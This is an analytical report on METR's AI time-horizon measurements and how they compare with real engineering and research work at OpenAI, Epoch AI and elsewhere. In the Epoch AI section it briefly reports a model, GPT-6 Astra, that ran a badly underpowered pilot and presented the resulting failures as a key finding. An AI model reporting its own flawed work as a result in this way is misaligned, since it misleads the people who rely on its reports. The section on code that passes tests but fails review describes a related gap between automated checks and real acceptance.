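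Most of the human times were rough. Kwa timed himself on one set of mathematics problems. For programming problems, he assumed 8 minutes for easy ones, 20 for medium and 40 for hard, based on his practice for job interviews. The estimated time horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, and METR found that the trends were also fairly sensitive to the assumed task lengths.

Time horizons didn't work for every benchmark. METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28 percent. Questions about videos didn't meet this standard. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes and 67 percent of those about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, which would imply a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. A question about a long video may take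 no more steps to answer than one about a short video, so video length isn't a good measure of the work involved.

SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, is a more troubling case. The price of a job should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. These jobs seem similar to METR's own tasks, and in January 2026 Kwa still didn't know why price made so little difference.

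The study also has a selection problem. People tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress, and METR dropped benchmarks for which a time horizon made no sense. METR notes that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that the benchmarks hardly cover. The similar growth rates are good evidence about work that is easy to set up and score, but much weaker evidence about other work.

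### Cybersecurity and unusual machine learning problems

Several independent estimates now cover cybersecurity. The table compares them with METR's figures and with those for WeirdML, the set of unusual machine learning problems that Epoch AI used to compare trends.

| Tasks | Horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's TH1.1 | 12 hours (Opus 4.6) | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
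| Computer use, METR 2025 | 40 to 100 times shorter than for software | similar to software |
| Cybersecurity, Peters 2025 | 6 minutes | about 5 months |
| Cybersecurity, Lyptus Research 2026 | about 3 hours | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 |
| Cybersecurity, AISI, 80% horizon | too long for the suite to measure well | 4.7 months, late 2024 to early 2026 |
| WeirdML | 38 hours (Opus 4.6) | 4.8 months, since 2023 |

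Two studies of offensive cybersecurity probably measured horizons on different scales, because their tasks, human completion times and test conditions differ. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) combined five benchmarks whose tasks were estimated to take experts between half a second and 25 hours. The later Lyptus study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, involved ten professional security experts. If the two results were treated as one series, horizons would have risen from 6 minutes to 3 hours in less than a year. That is almost five doublings, more than twice as fast as the trend in either study.

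In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any single model kept the second estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above the trend. AISI could not tell how far above, because only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI also calculated that METR's 80% horizons for software had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, which is close to the cyber trend. However, the conditions differ because AISI capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens per task, a fairly low limit that AISI says understates what frontier models can do.

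The WeirdML figures use no measured human times. For *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the benchmark's creator asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores on 17 tasks. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. His own estimates for three of the tasks were three to eight times lower than the models'. Using his estimates to correct the models' cut the horizons by a similar factor but changed the doubling time only from 4.8 to 5.7 months. The growth rate therefore hardly depends on the level of the horizons, which is close to guesswork.

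### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into METR's tasks but rejected the unit of measurement, calling the chart's vertical axis arbitrary. The time needed to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, while the time needed to answer a question depends on the subject, the reasoning involved and who is answering. They thought it was possible to assemble a reasonable set of such tasks on which GPT-4 had a horizon of 30 seconds, and another on which it had a horizon of 20 minutes.

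Across METR's whole suite, the logarithm of human time explains 83 percent of the variation in tasks' average success rates (*R*² = 0.83). But much of that comes from the difference between SWAA tasks, which take people seconds, and the rest. The forum user chelsea calculated *R*² separately for each collection and got 0.48 for HCAST, 0.27 for SWAA and 0.01 for RE-Bench. Using only HCAST tasks with measured human times lowered the HCAST figure to 0.41. Human time therefore explains about half of the variation in how hard tasks are for AI among the tasks that matter most for recent models.

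In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR researcher replied that a narrow range of task lengths necessarily lowers *R*². If every task took 47 minutes, human time would explain none of the variation, however well it measured difficulty. This explains the low *R*² for RE-Bench, where all the tasks take about eight hours. METR had added SWAA partly to widen the range. The reply is fair, but a wider range doesn't make human time any better at ranking the difficulty of two tasks that take people one hour and three hours.

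Models also tend to agree on which tasks are unexpectedly hard. Kwa and colleagues compared how far each model's results departed from what task length predicted and found an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Two of the hardest groups of tasks for their length involve guessing a hidden function when each test of a guess is costly. WeirdML hints at a similar pattern. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon for reaching high scores than for reaching low ones, perhaps because a high score can take one clever idea while a low one takes a lot of routine code. Two such tasks could take a person equally long, and an AI system would have a big advantage on the second. (With human times estimated by language models, this could also be an error in the estimates.)

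Marcus and Davis therefore seem right that the level is partly arbitrary. Their two imagined sets of tasks differ by a factor of 40, which is about the smallest gap METR later found between software and computer use. But their conclusion that nobody can meaningfully use the chart to make predictions doesn't follow. A fixed set of tasks can show how fast models improve at that kind of work even if its unit is somewhat arbitrary, and most other sets researchers have tried show improvement at a broadly similar rate.

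Their better argument was a warning that software may be a special case, because developers can easily generate practice problems and check the answers. The other benchmarks can't settle this, since nearly all of them also have answers that a computer can check. Settling it requires tasks that are hard to verify, and METR included some in its November 2026 measurements.

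## Measuring horizons longer than a working day

METR also needed new tasks in 2026 because the best agents it tested were completing most of the old ones, which left too few hard tasks to tell strong models apart. The longest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks are rated above 16 hours. In one of the longest, the agent has to repair a robot's control program so that the robot follows a curved path quickly even when its wheels slip.

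### How the ceiling arises

A time horizon has no maximum, unlike a benchmark score. METR's estimates can therefore keep rising as models come close to solving every task in its test suite, but the estimates become much less certain.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends further above the estimate (a factor of 5.5) than below it (a factor of 2.3) because METR has many tasks of under eight hours, and the model's successes on them rule out a very short horizon. Only failures on very long tasks could rule out a very long horizon, and the suite has few such tasks.

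In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may still be clearly better, but the task suite can't measure by how much.

A few long tasks provide little information about an agent's horizon. As a simplified example, suppose METR estimated the horizon from five 24-hour tasks and already knew that the agent's success curve was as steep as GPT-5's (*b* = 0.56).

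| Tasks completed | Estimated 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 14.5 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 40 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 133 hours |
| 5 of 5 | no upper limit |

Each extra success multiplies the estimated horizon by about three. If the agent completes all five tasks, maximum likelihood gives no finite estimate, because a longer horizon always makes a perfect record more probable. METR's fit also uses results on shorter tasks, so its estimates change less, but they still change a lot. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Joel Becker of METR as saying that adding or removing a single task could have changed the original estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

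The number of tasks needed for a given precision is easy to work out roughly. With *n* unrelated tasks near the horizon, each attempted once, the standard error of the success rate is 0.5/√*n*. Around the 50 percent point, doubling the horizon changes the success rate by about *b*/4. Dividing the first by the second gives the standard error of the horizon, measured in doublings:

2 / (*b*√*n*).

For a curve like GPT-5's, 50 tasks give a standard error of half a doubling, so the 95 percent interval extends by a factor of two in either direction. With five tasks, the factor is almost nine. Opus 4.6 has a flatter curve, with a steepness of about 0.41 calculated from its two published horizons, so it would need about 90 tasks for the same factor of two.

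Easy tasks can't make up for the shortage of hard ones. Opus 4.6 succeeded 98 percent of the time on the 82 tasks that take people less than four minutes. By the same kind of calculation, those 82 tasks provide about as much information about its horizon as six tasks near the horizon would, and even that assumes the logistic curve has the right shape across a several-hundredfold range of task lengths.

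The ceiling affects the 50% horizon first. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is only about 70 minutes, and TH1.1 has plenty of tasks shorter and longer than that. TH1.1 could therefore still measure the 80% horizon for a while after the 50% horizon has become unmeasurable. This would be only a partial fix, because the 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve and on a few failures on easy tasks.

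The ceiling also makes it hard to detect changes in the growth rate. Lee pointed out in April 2026 that the estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. But the interval was so wide that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact. David Rein stressed on Twitter that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

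### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's first results from TH2, which adds tasks of up to 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. They estimated that the horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95 percent interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

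In April, Lee had calculated that with a doubling time of six or seven months, models would be able to do week-long tasks during 2027. They reached that level in 2026. The comparison isn't exact, because the two suites contain different tasks, but like the new doubling time, it suggests faster growth.

At a doubling time of 4.9 months, the slow end of the interval, horizons grow about 5-fold in a year, so a 40-hour horizon would reach five or six working weeks. At 2.1 months, the fast end, they grow about 50-fold, and the same horizon would reach a full working year. The interval excludes the old seven-month doubling time but includes both of the faster estimates from TH1.1 (131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024). The update is therefore good evidence that growth is still much faster than it was before 2024, but weak evidence about whether the rate has changed since.

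Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, as Faisal also reports. That was already true of the longest tasks in TH1.1, but it matters more now that the best models' horizons fall among the estimated tasks. Over a year of growth, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5.1 months if the longest tasks alone took people half as long as estimated, or 2.8 months if they took twice as long. A consistent twofold error in those estimates could therefore change the growth rate by about the width of the upper half of the published interval.

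It isn't clear whether errors in the estimated human times would make the new horizons too short or too long. People often underestimate how long large projects take, which would shorten the horizons, but random errors in the times would lengthen them, as they do on TH1.1. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in human times hardly affects the doubling time, but this is only mildly reassuring because the finding concerns METR's earlier tasks, most of which people had completed.

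Agents also succeeded somewhat less often on tasks that were costly for their length. Human time therefore leaves out part of what makes both long and short tasks hard for AI. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. There could be another flat stretch between one week and five weeks, like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes. If so, a small improvement would produce a huge jump in the horizon. The TH1.1 data stop at about 30 hours, so they can't be used to check this.

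TH2 will also have a limit on the horizons it can measure reliably. On TH1.1, measurements became unreliable at 16 hours, about half the length of the longest tasks. If the same proportion holds for TH2, its limit is around 100 hours. A 40-hour horizon is 1.3 doublings below that, or less than five months of growth at the new rate.

### Work without quick feedback

Most of METR's longer tasks still have answers that a computer can check, which makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Choosing a new research direction gives a clear signal of success only months later, if at all. METR therefore added some tasks that require judgment and matter for automating AI research.

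In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees found none of them useful. In another test, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR concluded that models have weaker judgment than experts when feedback isn't clear and fast.

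Models have improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the designs from a year ago "clearly below the bar", and rated those from newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". None of the designs was useful, however, so the bar is probably lower than the standard METR would apply to an evaluation it meant to run.

These results can't be placed on the time-horizon chart. A person might need a week to design a good evaluation, but a model that fails at this doesn't necessarily have a horizon below one week, because it may fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. The scores also depend on the taste of a small number of METR employees. There are few such tasks, so a rise from one verbal grade to the next is weak evidence of how fast models are improving. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks of this kind are "much harder to study, and especially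 to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

Even so, the tests are a useful check on what a week-long horizon means. Someone writing a well-specified program for a week can run it every few minutes to see whether it works, while a researcher has to decide which experiment is worth running and may not learn for a long time whether that choice was right. If models are much weaker at research than at this kind of programming, their measured horizons exaggerate how much research they can take over. OpenAI reported a similar gap that month between METR's original tasks and the real tasks its own employees assign to models. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move toward more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said that much more work is needed.

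### What it costs to time people for weeks

Paying people to do the tasks would make the human times more accurate. Lee calculated that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at $50 an hour. At the $100 an hour that METR has advertised for software engineers, it would cost $16,000, or up to $40,000 with full bonuses.

One attempt per task isn't enough, because some people fail and the rest differ widely in speed. If people succeeded about half the time, as METR's earlier baseliners did, three successes on a 160-hour task would take about six attempts. A factor-of-two interval for a curve like GPT-5's would require 50 such tasks, so METR would have to pay for 48,000 hours of work, 19 times as much as for all of TH1.0. This would cost $4.8 million before bonuses. The total could be lower if people who fail give up early, or higher if fewer than half succeed.

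Recruiting may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers, since many would have to leave their jobs to take part. Someone who kept a job and worked on the task for ten hours a week would need 16 weeks to finish, and by then the best models' horizon would have doubled. Even for the shorter tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, collecting an incomplete set of human times took several years of researchers' work.

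Long tasks also fit the method less well. METR wants self-contained tasks that can't be divided among several people. Many afternoon-long tasks meet both conditions, but a project of several weeks usually depends on colleagues, other projects and decisions that change along the way. Lee adds that people may not agree on whether such a project was done well, and that employers already struggle to judge this when people do the work. A 200-hour task that meets METR's conditions may therefore be unusual, and an employer could learn little from it about a normal 200-hour project, even if the time a person needs for it was measured accurately.

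### Cheaper ways to measure long work

Estimating how long a task would take a person costs very little, and METR already relies on such estimates for most of its long tasks. The estimates would be more trustworthy if METR timed people on a random sample of those tasks and used the results to correct the other estimates. Even ten timed tasks could reveal that the estimates are consistently off by a factor of two or three.

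Language models could also estimate how long tasks take. Researchers could ask them about tasks with known human times, measure their errors, and correct their other estimates accordingly. But nearly all the tasks with known times are shorter than 30 hours, so the correction would have to be extrapolated to tasks several times longer. Language models also gave widely differing estimates for WeirdML, which suggests that their estimates may be unreliable.

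Another option is to find tasks whose length is roughly known because people have already done the work. Epoch AI and METR tried something like this with MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program. Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which Epoch AI believes would take an engineer weeks. The same model had a horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1. These results are compatible, because an agent with that horizon should complete some much longer tasks, and when the program already exists, it is mostly clear what the copy has to do. But METR could have measured a much longer horizon for Opus 4.6 by adding many such tasks. MirrorCode turned out to be less representative of METR's other tasks, and models had already solved part of it before it was finished.

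METR has also begun to rely less on the horizon itself. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and used only five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another was a set of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's AI research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. Difficult tasks like these can measure this more directly than a horizon can. The speedrun also has no pass mark, so a better agent can always get a better time, but seconds of training time don't translate into hours of human work. Five tasks are far too few to support a trend, and METR's summary wasn't fully independent, since Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR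 approved it.

The most promising alternative is probably to measure how much faster people work with AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

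This design avoids the main cost problem, because each participant works for eight hours however capable the model is. Random assignment also means stronger participants shouldn't systematically end up with the better model. But the speed-up compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI. To link many generations of models, METR would have to multiply a series of such comparisons, and the errors would accumulate. The pilot also covered only one task, and a script's running time is easy to measure, so the result may not carry over to work that depends on judgment.

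## Benchmark horizons compared with real engineering work

In TH1.1, a program checks whether the agent succeeded on each task. At a software company, someone usually reviews code before it goes into the product and can reject it even if it runs correctly.

### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In its August 2025 study *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR compared automated test results with manual code review. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects, and 38 percent of its solutions passed the maintainers' tests. METR's researchers then reviewed the code as a maintainer would and found that none of it could be merged as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, inadequate documentation and violations of the project's formatting rules. Fixing a solution that had passed the tests would have taken a person 26 minutes on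 average, about a third of the time the whole task took.

Code that needs repair still has some value. If an agent has a 38 percent chance of reducing a 77-minute task to a 26-minute repair, it saves 19 minutes on average, minus the time someone spends checking whether the code works. But a benchmark would record the runs that need repair as complete successes.

For a larger study from March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to judge 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the PRs that passed the benchmark's tests. Because maintainers are inconsistent, METR also had them judge 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68 percent of these, and the estimate of one half is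 adjusted for this. The agents got one attempt each, whereas human contributors can revise a change after the first review, so the study doesn't show that the agents were unable to write acceptable code.

Stricter scoring can shorten a horizon a lot. Suppose reviewers reject 30% of the solutions that pass the tests, regardless of task length. An agent then has to pass the tests 71% of the time to have half of its work accepted. On GPT-5's original success curve, that pass rate corresponds to tasks of about 45 minutes, so its 50% horizon would fall from 137 minutes to about 45. If reviewers rejected half of all passing solutions, the agent would need to pass the tests every time, and it would have no 50% horizon.

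Rejection is probably less common on very short tasks, which leave little room for bad style, so the real effect should be milder than this. The growth rate is less affected. If reviewers reject the same share of every model's passing solutions, and the curves keep the same steepness, the doubling time doesn't change. It would change if newer models wrote more acceptable code, or if training against automatic tests made their code worse in ways the tests don't check.

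### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe how agents perform real work because their own researchers delegate tasks to them. OpenAI published such data in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), agents working without human intervention completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that take a human two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

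An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains how the company estimates success. An AI agent classifies the tasks that researchers requested by looking for evidence of what happened. OpenAI sorts the tasks by the estimated time a human would take and excludes those with an uncertain outcome. Its chart of success over time omits points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

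This evidence is much weaker than METR's because nobody timed a person on these tasks and no fixed test defined success. The published success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. The remaining tasks are probably more often ones a computer can check, so if agents do worse on the excluded tasks, the published rates are too high. But these are tasks that somebody wanted done, unlike METR's.

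Success also varies widely by kind of work. In a TechRadar article on the same data, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to produce answers). A change in which tasks people delegate can therefore look like progress. If checks on training runs rose from 10 to 40 percent of tasks, and inference coding made up the rest, the average success rate would rise from 30 to 47 percent even if no model improved.

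OpenAI's task mix changed, and The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of the gain. But OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If tasks within each length group also became harder, the rates understate how much the agents improved.

OpenAI counts only unassisted successes. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, an unassisted success rate of 35 percent would mean that more than 70 percent of those tasks succeeded, with or without help. People can intervene for reasons other than a stuck agent, such as changing their mind about what they want. In METR's tests, the instructions never change and the agents never get help.

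### A horizon from OpenAI's figures

Fitting the logistic success curve that METR uses to these rates gives rough horizons. For the table, the curve passes through each group's rate, plotted at the group's midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
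| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. This is somewhat slower than METR's estimate of 3.6 months on TH2 and just above the 4.9-month upper bound of its interval. At these rates, the gap between the two measures would have widened by about half since March.

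The 80% horizon is much less trustworthy, because neither group of tasks has a success rate near 80%. It barely moved in this calculation because the agents gained relatively more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The curve is drawn through only two points, both at task lengths of several hours, so it is weak evidence about tasks that take about 15 minutes.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The October curve gives a 17 percent chance of unassisted success on a task that takes three eight-hour days. OpenAI's claim therefore holds in the sense that the system sometimes finishes such a task alone, but it would usually need a person's help.

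### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data and comparable figures from Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents do in practice. Google's figures come from the model card, or technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam found that, at 80 percent success, horizons inferred from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

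His explanation is that benchmark designers end up with clear-cut tasks because a machine has to be able to mark each one as success or failure. He credits METR with understanding this problem and trying to fix it, as Kinniment and colleagues did by adding some hard-to-verify tasks to their November measurements. He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart.

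Naam estimates the models' benchmark horizons rather than measuring them directly. He converts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index (ECI) into the horizon METR would be expected to find. The ratios of 33 and 41 use the estimated horizon of the matching company's model. A second comparison uses the best model from any company on 1 September, whose estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's.

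Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios shows that he must have used internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same internal figures in both comparisons, the ratios of 33 and 41 imply benchmark horizons of 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

Those two benchmark figures look reasonable. METR's November results put the 50% horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at around 40 hours, and 80% horizons have recently been five to ten times shorter, which gives four to eight hours. The 26.7-hour figure is much harder to believe. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would have required the best 80% horizon to double every six and a half weeks, more than twice as fast as METR's central estimate for TH2. The ratios of 133 and 177 are therefore best ignored.

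The choice of threshold makes the gap look larger. At 50 percent success, the time horizon is roughly 40 hours on METR's tasks, 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's rates. The gap is still very large, but this estimate uses success rates near those OpenAI observed and needs no conversion from ECI scores.

### How much of the gap is real

Naam's essay lists three of his critics' objections: that some delegated tasks were impossible, that ECI is the wrong index, and that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he examined.

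Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap at 80 percent. METR checks that a person can do its tasks and removes faulty ones when it finds them, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to reproduce a result that was an accident. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of delegated tasks is impossible. If it were 15 percent at OpenAI, leaving those tasks out would raise the October success rates to 54 and 41 percent. The implied 80% horizon would rise from 16 to 34 minutes, and the 50% horizon only to three and a half hours. If more than 20 percent were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon.

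The objection to the index is correct, but the error is small. ECI covers mathematics and other subjects as well as software, and OpenAI's models are relatively better at mathematics. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general score of 166 and a software score of 164, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gets 164 in general and 167 on software. Converting from the general score therefore makes Astra's software horizon somewhat too long. But the two-point error is only half the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and even the full gain from one model generation lengthens the horizon by much less than a factor of 33.

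Whether Anthropic is ahead is hard to test. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published comparable figures, and he criticizes its redactions in METR's study. A lead could affect his second comparison, which uses the best model from any company, but it can't explain the first, which compares figures within a single company. METR's separate evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 also suggests that strong benchmark results don't imply full automation. METR (2026) considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research and development.

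Researchers' choice of tasks is a more serious complication than either of these. Most people stop giving agents work that agents have shown they can't do, which raises the success rate. But they also stop thinking of routine work as a task once agents handle it reliably, and try something harder, which lowers the rate. If everyone always delegated tasks at the limit of what the current model could do, the success rate would stay near the middle however fast the models improved. That might partly explain the slow growth Naam found from June to October. A fixed suite like METR's avoids this problem, but it consists of tasks that nobody needed done.

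METR's human times are for newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates are presumably for a researcher who already knows the project. When METR compared contractors with maintainers, the contractors were at least five times slower. If METR's baseliners were five times slower than a researcher who knows the project, the factor of 18 at 50 percent success would fall to less than four. The correction should be smaller in practice, because METR picks tasks that need little background. Even so, this difference in human times could be the largest single reason why the two kinds of horizon differ, and it would exist even if agents did no worse on real work.

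Naam is right that an 80% horizon of several hours does not guarantee similar success on ordinary delegated tasks, and the measured success rates are enough to show this. His ratios are much weaker evidence that models are 33 to 41 times less capable than the benchmarks suggest, because they combine results from different people and scoring methods and include an unknown number of impossible tasks. At 50% success, horizons on real work seem likely to be several times shorter than the benchmarks suggest, with a larger gap on work that depends on judgment.

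### Work that colleagues have to accept

Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. It grades the results by the standards it applies to staff. Each task has a rubric listing the requirements for a good answer, and a score of 100 percent means Epoch AI would be content to automate the task.

Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026) that the best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. They stress that this isn't a 65 percent success rate. A manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task, and the requirements that models meet may be the easy ones.

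GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the tested models. Fable 5.1 put too much into a chart, even though it had many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style to learn from. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearly defined. The pilot experiment might well pass an automatic check, since the code ran and produced a report.

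Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the employee standard.

"None met the standard" is weaker evidence against the models than it sounds, for two reasons. First, managers also send back people's first drafts, and the SWE-bench maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged. Second, Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them, so as long as it continues, the remaining tasks will always be ones that models fail. It dropped basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. The number of tasks removed would be a better measure of progress, and Hong and colleagues report only one so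 far.

Agents have also improved quickly on work judged by people, not just on machine-scored work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on paid freelance projects, where human evaluators compare an agent's work with a professional's. The best agent at the benchmark's release produced acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent, a sixfold rise and about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.8. Most of these projects are in fields such as architecture, animation and graphic design, and the newer agents also had better scaffolds, so the results can't be converted into a software time horizon.

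### Does AI save engineers time?

An agent might make an engineer faster even if it can't finish a task alone. If checking the work takes too long, an agent that can finish the task might not save the engineer any time. Since 2025, METR has tried to directly measure the time saved.

METR's first trial took place in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet they thought it had sped them up by about 20 percent (Kwa, 2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of that period, had a horizon of around an hour on METR's suite, but that horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the code, unlike the developers in the trial. The tools behind the slowdown are long out of date, but the trial is still a useful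 warning about people's own estimates, which were wrong by about 40 percentage points.

METR started a follow-up later in 2025, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the design. Developers who returned from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and new recruits were 4 percent faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks they expected AI to help with, because they didn't want to risk having to work without it.

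This kind of selection can completely hide a large effect. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs for four of ten one-hour tasks and make no difference to the other six. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the results will show no speed-up, although AI would have saved two of the ten hours.

A second difficulty is that many developers now run several agents at once, so the time from start to finish of a task no longer shows how much of a person's time it used. A developer may spend ten minutes on instructions and review during an agent's two-hour task, and work on something else in between. By July, Kwa wrote that developers' preference for AI had ruled out a new randomized trial with an AI-free group.

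Surveys are easier to run but reintroduce the problem of self-assessment. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI roughly doubled their output. The survey asked separately about speed, meaning how much faster a task goes, and value, meaning what a person's team or managers would consider worthwhile. The two differ when people use AI for things they would otherwise have left undone. For example, an agent may build a project dashboard twenty times faster than its owner could have, but nobody would have spent two days building it without AI.

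### From lines of code to research output

Kwa tried to get around self-reports by starting from the amount of code. Anthropic had disclosed that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take up a share β of a researcher's time, other work hasn't become any faster, and code output has grown by a factor *M*, a standard economic model (the Cobb-Douglas production function) gives an increase in total output of

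*M*^β.

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers produce 2.8 times as much as before. This figure stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily extra code can substitute for other work. It varies so little because researchers would shift their time towards or away from coding, and the observed eightfold increase already reflects this.

The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by 1.83, a rough central value, leaves 4.4 times as much code. Kwa also thinks AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Correcting for both lowers the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1. His best guess was about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

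OpenAI's November data, as reported by The Rundown AI, include a survey of 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, each person's output rises by two thirds. This is a rough estimate, since respondents may have been generous to the tools or protective of their colleagues. Agent running time per OpenAI researcher grew far more, rising elevenfold to 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day in October.

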